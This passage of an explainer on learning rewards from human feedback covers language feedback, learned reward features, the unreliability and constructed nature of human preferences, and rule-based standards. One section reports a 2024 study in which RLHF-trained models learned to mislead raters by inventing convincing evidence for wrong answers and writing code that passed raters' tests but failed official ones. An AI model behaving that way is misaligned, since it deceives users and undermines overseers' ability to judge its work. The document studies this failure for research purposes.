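The researchers first train two networks to represent clips and sentences as lists of numbers, so that adding a sentence's list to a clip's gives the list for an improved clip. Suppose a clip scores 0.2 for distance from the stove and 0.5 for speed, and the person's sentence adds 0.3 to the distance score. The learner infers that the person prefers (0.5, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.5). It also infers that they prefer (0.5, 0.5) to what other sentences would have produced, such as (0.2, 0.8) for "move faster", because they could have typed those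 sentences but didn't.

Ten people tried both this language method and ordinary comparisons on a robot arm that had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. On average, they rated the language method 23.9% higher and needed 11.3% less time per question with it, including typing. But only six found it convenient, compared with eight for ordinary comparisons.

Language could in principle reveal a criterion that the designers never thought of. This study doesn't test that, because the researchers generated the training sentences from three features they chose themselves: speed, distance from the pan and success at picking up the spoon. They acknowledge that the system can handle feedback only about objects it saw in training.

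### Learning a missing feature

A learner can also search for the criterion its reward function is missing. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) started with a driving reward that added up four hand-written features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding collisions. It then added a fifth, which a small neural network computed from the car's position, heading, speed and distance from another car. The paper trained the network on each driver's comparisons, so the fifth feature could capture preferences of that driver that the other four missed.

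Fifteen licensed drivers each made 100 comparisons for training and 75 more for testing. The extra feature improved prediction accuracy for 14 of them, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-written features already predicted best. Adding more than one learned feature made little further difference.

The drawback is that nobody wrote the new feature down, so the researchers had to plot its values to find out what it rewarded. For one driver, it peaked sharply when the car pointed straight down the road. One of the written features already rewarded this, but with a gentler peak.

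A learned feature is also limited to the information its designers give it. A feature computed from the number of facts and sentences wouldn't fix the ferry company's formula, because the network would also need the passenger's question as input.

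## Is a person's quick judgement what they actually value?

Katz and colleagues counted their extra driving feature as an improvement because it predicted drivers' choices better. Most reward-learning methods likewise evaluate a reward by how well it agrees with the judgements people give, which makes sense only if those judgements are worth copying.

### Taking judgements at face value

For some things, it is hard to see what besides a person's quick judgement could count as what they value. If a listener likes one melody more than another, no expert can show that the listener is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper on combining human and AI raters, describes human preferences as an area where people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI. Anyone who wants to correct such judgements has to say whose view should replace them, and that view is also a judgement.

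The argument works best when people judge on their own behalf and know what they are getting. The ferry company's raters aren't passengers, and they never find out whether the answer they chose helped anyone. People can also misjudge their own experiences, as the cold-water students arguably did when they chose more pain.

### Raters who accept wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people find convincing. It used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether a model's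 program worked, and they could write and run their own tests.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and one trained on general comparisons of chatbot answers. They had too little human data for the programming task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. They chose this reward because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

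| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that raters accepted | All verdicts that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general comparisons | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Each cell gives the figure before and after training. Raters' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although the outputs were hardly more correct. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than guessing between two answers, which would be wrong half the time.

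The raters don't seem to have been careless. A correct verdict on the reading task paid twice as much as a wrong one, and raters used their full three minutes on both the original model's answers and the trained model's. But the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read and better at passing the kind of tests that raters write. One passed every test its rater tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%.

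When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that rewarding what raters believe caused the damage. The models had only 7 billion parameters, so the effect could be larger or smaller in current chatbots. For the reading task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so the experiment compares hurried and unhurried human judgement, and training exploited the difference.

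More recent studies also find that raters miss a lot. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators relied heavily on an answer's length, formality and number of citations. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for an AI model. The researchers chose tasks because they were hard for models, so these figures don't describe everyday rating. The groups were right and the AI was wrong on 12.7% of items, so always choosing the right answer when the two differed would raise accuracy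 to 78.0%.

That benefit was hard to get. When an AI model offered raters three possible answers with reasons, they were right on 20.6% of the items the AI got wrong, compared with 36.7% without help. On the other items, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help than without. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't show that the help caused the differences.

### One behaviour, opposite values

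If judgements are fallible evidence of what people value, a learner has to separate people's values from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle this. They describe a person with a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Together they produce the person's behaviour, the policy π:

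$$p(R) = \pi$$

Even a learner that knows π completely can't work out R, because for any R there is some planner that leads to the same behaviour. At least three explanations always fit:

- The person is rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The person wants nothing and would act this way regardless.
- The person wants the opposite and always picks the worst option.

The choice rule from Jeon and colleagues has the same problem. Its predictions depend only on the product of the reliability β and the reward r. Since (−β)(−r) = βr, a person with the opposite values who reliably chooses against them would behave identically in every situation. Learners normally avoid this by assuming that β is positive, but they don't observe this.

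Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want to win money or to flatter Bob by losing to him. Suppose calling wins or loses £100 and folding is worth nothing (the numbers are invented).

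| What Alice wants | How she judges Bob's hand | Her estimated chance of winning | Expected winnings if she calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win money | By the odds of the cards | 98% | +£96 |
| To lose to Bob | By how confident he seems | 20% | −£60 |

Calling is the sensible choice in both rows, so it doesn't reveal which Alice wants.

Scientists often resolve this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the explanation that a person wants nothing and just acts this way is about as simple as possible, because it adds almost nothing to a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation has to include details about people's biases, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate and why it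 has less effect for wine. The claim that realistic explanations are always longer is only a conjecture. But reversing both the values and the planner adds very little length in any reasonable programming language, so we can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its opposite.

### What a few assumptions can do

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. The researchers hope that a few such assumptions will be enough. For example, if we assume that Alice acts sensibly when she has all the facts, we can learn what she wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards.

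Tan and colleagues suggest assuming that people use their limited time and attention reasonably well. Under that assumption, mistakes are more likely in hard or hurried decisions, so a learner would give more weight to choices that people had thought about for longer. This would favour the unhurried readers in Wen and colleagues' study over the raters who had three minutes.

In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans simulate a person who has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumes people are rational, apart from random slips, wrongly concludes with high confidence that the person doesn't think the paper is worth the effort. A learner that also allows for procrastination never becomes confident of this.

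In Steinhardt and Evans's other, harder example, a long-term smoker named Bob would keep smoking even if someone offered him a treatment that always worked. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately across many situations. But he may be in denial about the health risks, or believe that he would start again anyway. Steinhardt and Evans think an AI assistant should not encourage his habit by offering him cigarettes at random moments, so it needs more than accurate predictions of what he will do.

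They mention relying on what people choose after reflection, but say this is hard to turn into a safe and practical algorithm. Reflection can also mislead people, as the jam study suggests.

*Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) studies people who know that they will face temptation. Suppose someone wants to eat salad but always gives in to cake when it is available. A learner that treats every meal as a rational choice will conclude that this person prefers cake. But the same person would rather go to a café that serves only salad than to one that serves both. Someone who never felt tempted would have no reason to avoid the extra option, so the choice of café shows that this person wants to avoid eating cake.

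Milli shows that if a learner models people who face temptation as rational and ignores the temptation, it can't recover what they want. It can recover this from their comparisons between menus. For n items, it needs on the order of n² log n comparisons, or n log n for an approximate answer. The method assumes that people foresee their own temptation. If Bob is in denial about his, he has no reason to choose a shop that doesn't sell cigarettes, so the method could infer his preferences incorrectly.

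Milli also applied a method with a weaker assumption to data from millions of Twitter users. The method uses a request not to see a post as a clear signal and learns how the user's other behaviour relates to it, without assuming that every click, like and reply is a rational choice. Milli assessed the results qualitatively, so they don't establish how accurately the method measures what users value.

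### Preferences made up on the spot

All these methods assume that people have a settled preference to find. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described cases where people choose A over B but rate B higher on a numerical scale. For instance, a person might choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but put a higher price on the chance of winning the large one. No pair of scores for the two options fits both answers. A reward model trained on this person's choices would disagree with one trained on their ratings, even if both fit their data perfectly. Slovic later argued that people often construct preferences when asked for them, using whatever considerations stand out at the time.

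*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same thing happens when people rate chatbots. One rater scored the same routine chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave two similar requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems harmfulness scores of 100 and 0.

To see how common such differences are, the researchers looked at 281 cases where a person rated two requests with the same meaning but different wording. The ratings were within 15 points in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. They also classified 44 cases where someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart, attributing 25 to raters who had no real preference and 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. Since they selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, the counts don't show how often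 people lack preferences in general.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many preferences are real, particularly when one answer is clearly better. They expect a real preference to stay the same over time and across different wordings, and to predict what the person does. A constructed preference can still be useful. For example, if someone chooses A in three contexts out of four, it is reasonable to treat this as a weak preference for A.

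Collecting more ratings won't remove inconsistencies that shift scores in one direction. In the harm ratings, less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the others. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The researchers don't know whether removing those raters would produce a better reward model, and the consistent raters aren't necessarily right about harm.

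In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when somebody changes their answer. Fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot responses and explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They did not report the swap in 91% of these cases. One person had chosen a cautious explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

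The page showed only one response, so some people may have forgotten which one they chose. Some of their explanations also matched their original choice. The study is therefore better evidence that people's reasons are unreliable than that their first choices were arbitrary. In a separate experiment, Wu randomly reversed 10% of the preference labels, and a reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Developers who check only accuracy could easily miss unreliable labels.

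### Standards for a role

Tan and colleagues argue that an AI system should aim to meet standards suited to its role rather than satisfy preferences, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. Raters' judgements would then be evidence about whether an answer meets a standard. Tan and colleagues think much of current practice already works this way, since developers typically ask raters how well a response follows instructions, not whether they would personally enjoy it. At the ferry company, the standard might be what a good ticket clerk would tell a passenger in a hurry.

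This approach changes how developers should treat disagreement. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that could produce copyrighted short stories. Developers can follow the majority if the aim is to please users immediately, but if legal and moral considerations also matter, Tan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. Similarly, if most raters don't recognise a form of discrimination, developers could give more weight to the judgements of the people it harms.

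The proposed standards for a general-purpose assistant include admitting uncertainty about what the user wants, respecting other people's interests and not pretending to know the answer to a hard choice. If a family can't decide between a funny eulogy and a solemn one, a good assistant would help them understand the options and leave the decision to them. Unlike giving each eulogy a single score, this standard doesn't require one to be better than the other.

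But somebody still has to judge whether an answer meets the standard. Wen and colleagues gave their raters a clear standard, correctness, and the trained models still misled them. Other standards are less clear, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" might mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, with each applying their own meaning consistently. Better instructions can reduce this problem, but it is hard to set a standard for a poem without referring to what readers like.

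### When simple formulas beat experts

The case for explicit rules is good when a standard specifies an outcome that people can check. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. According to a passage quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, and the formula did about as well as the clinician or better in all but one. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* later reviewed 136 studies and reached much the same conclusion.

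The formulas can be simple. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) presents evidence that even "improper" linear models predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition does. Unlike "proper" models, these don't use the weights that give the best possible predictions. An improper model might give every factor equal weight.

One of Dawes's formulas subtracts how often a couple argues from how often they have sex. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, reports that all 12 unhappy couples in one dataset argued more often than they had sex, while 28 of 30 happy couples did the opposite, so the formula classified 40 of the 42 couples correctly. The sample is small, and no expert tried to classify the same couples.

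One advantage of a formula is that it always produces the same result from the same facts, unlike the person who gave one greeting three very different scores. People still choose the factors and often supply the data. Grove and Meehl include interviewers' ratings among the information that a formula can combine. They compare two ways of combining information, and their comparison doesn't imply that human impressions are useless.

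The ferry company could use this approach if it recorded whether passengers arrived on time with the right ticket. It could then fit a formula that predicts which answers lead to that outcome. If the formula scored concise answers higher and a rater preferred padded ones, the company could check which answers led to more missed boats.

Even a formula that predicts well may not be safe to optimise. A couple could raise their score on Dawes's formula by no longer speaking to each other, because they would argue less.

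Taste is different because there is usually no separate outcome to check. A formula may predict which poem readers will prefer, and the written criteria in Spangher and colleagues' study did this fairly well for some kinds of writing. But if the formula scores one poem higher and readers consistently prefer another, the company that wrote the formula has no outcome, such as a missed boat, to show that the readers are wrong. It could ask them again a week later, when they have had time to think, but their answer would still be a judgement.
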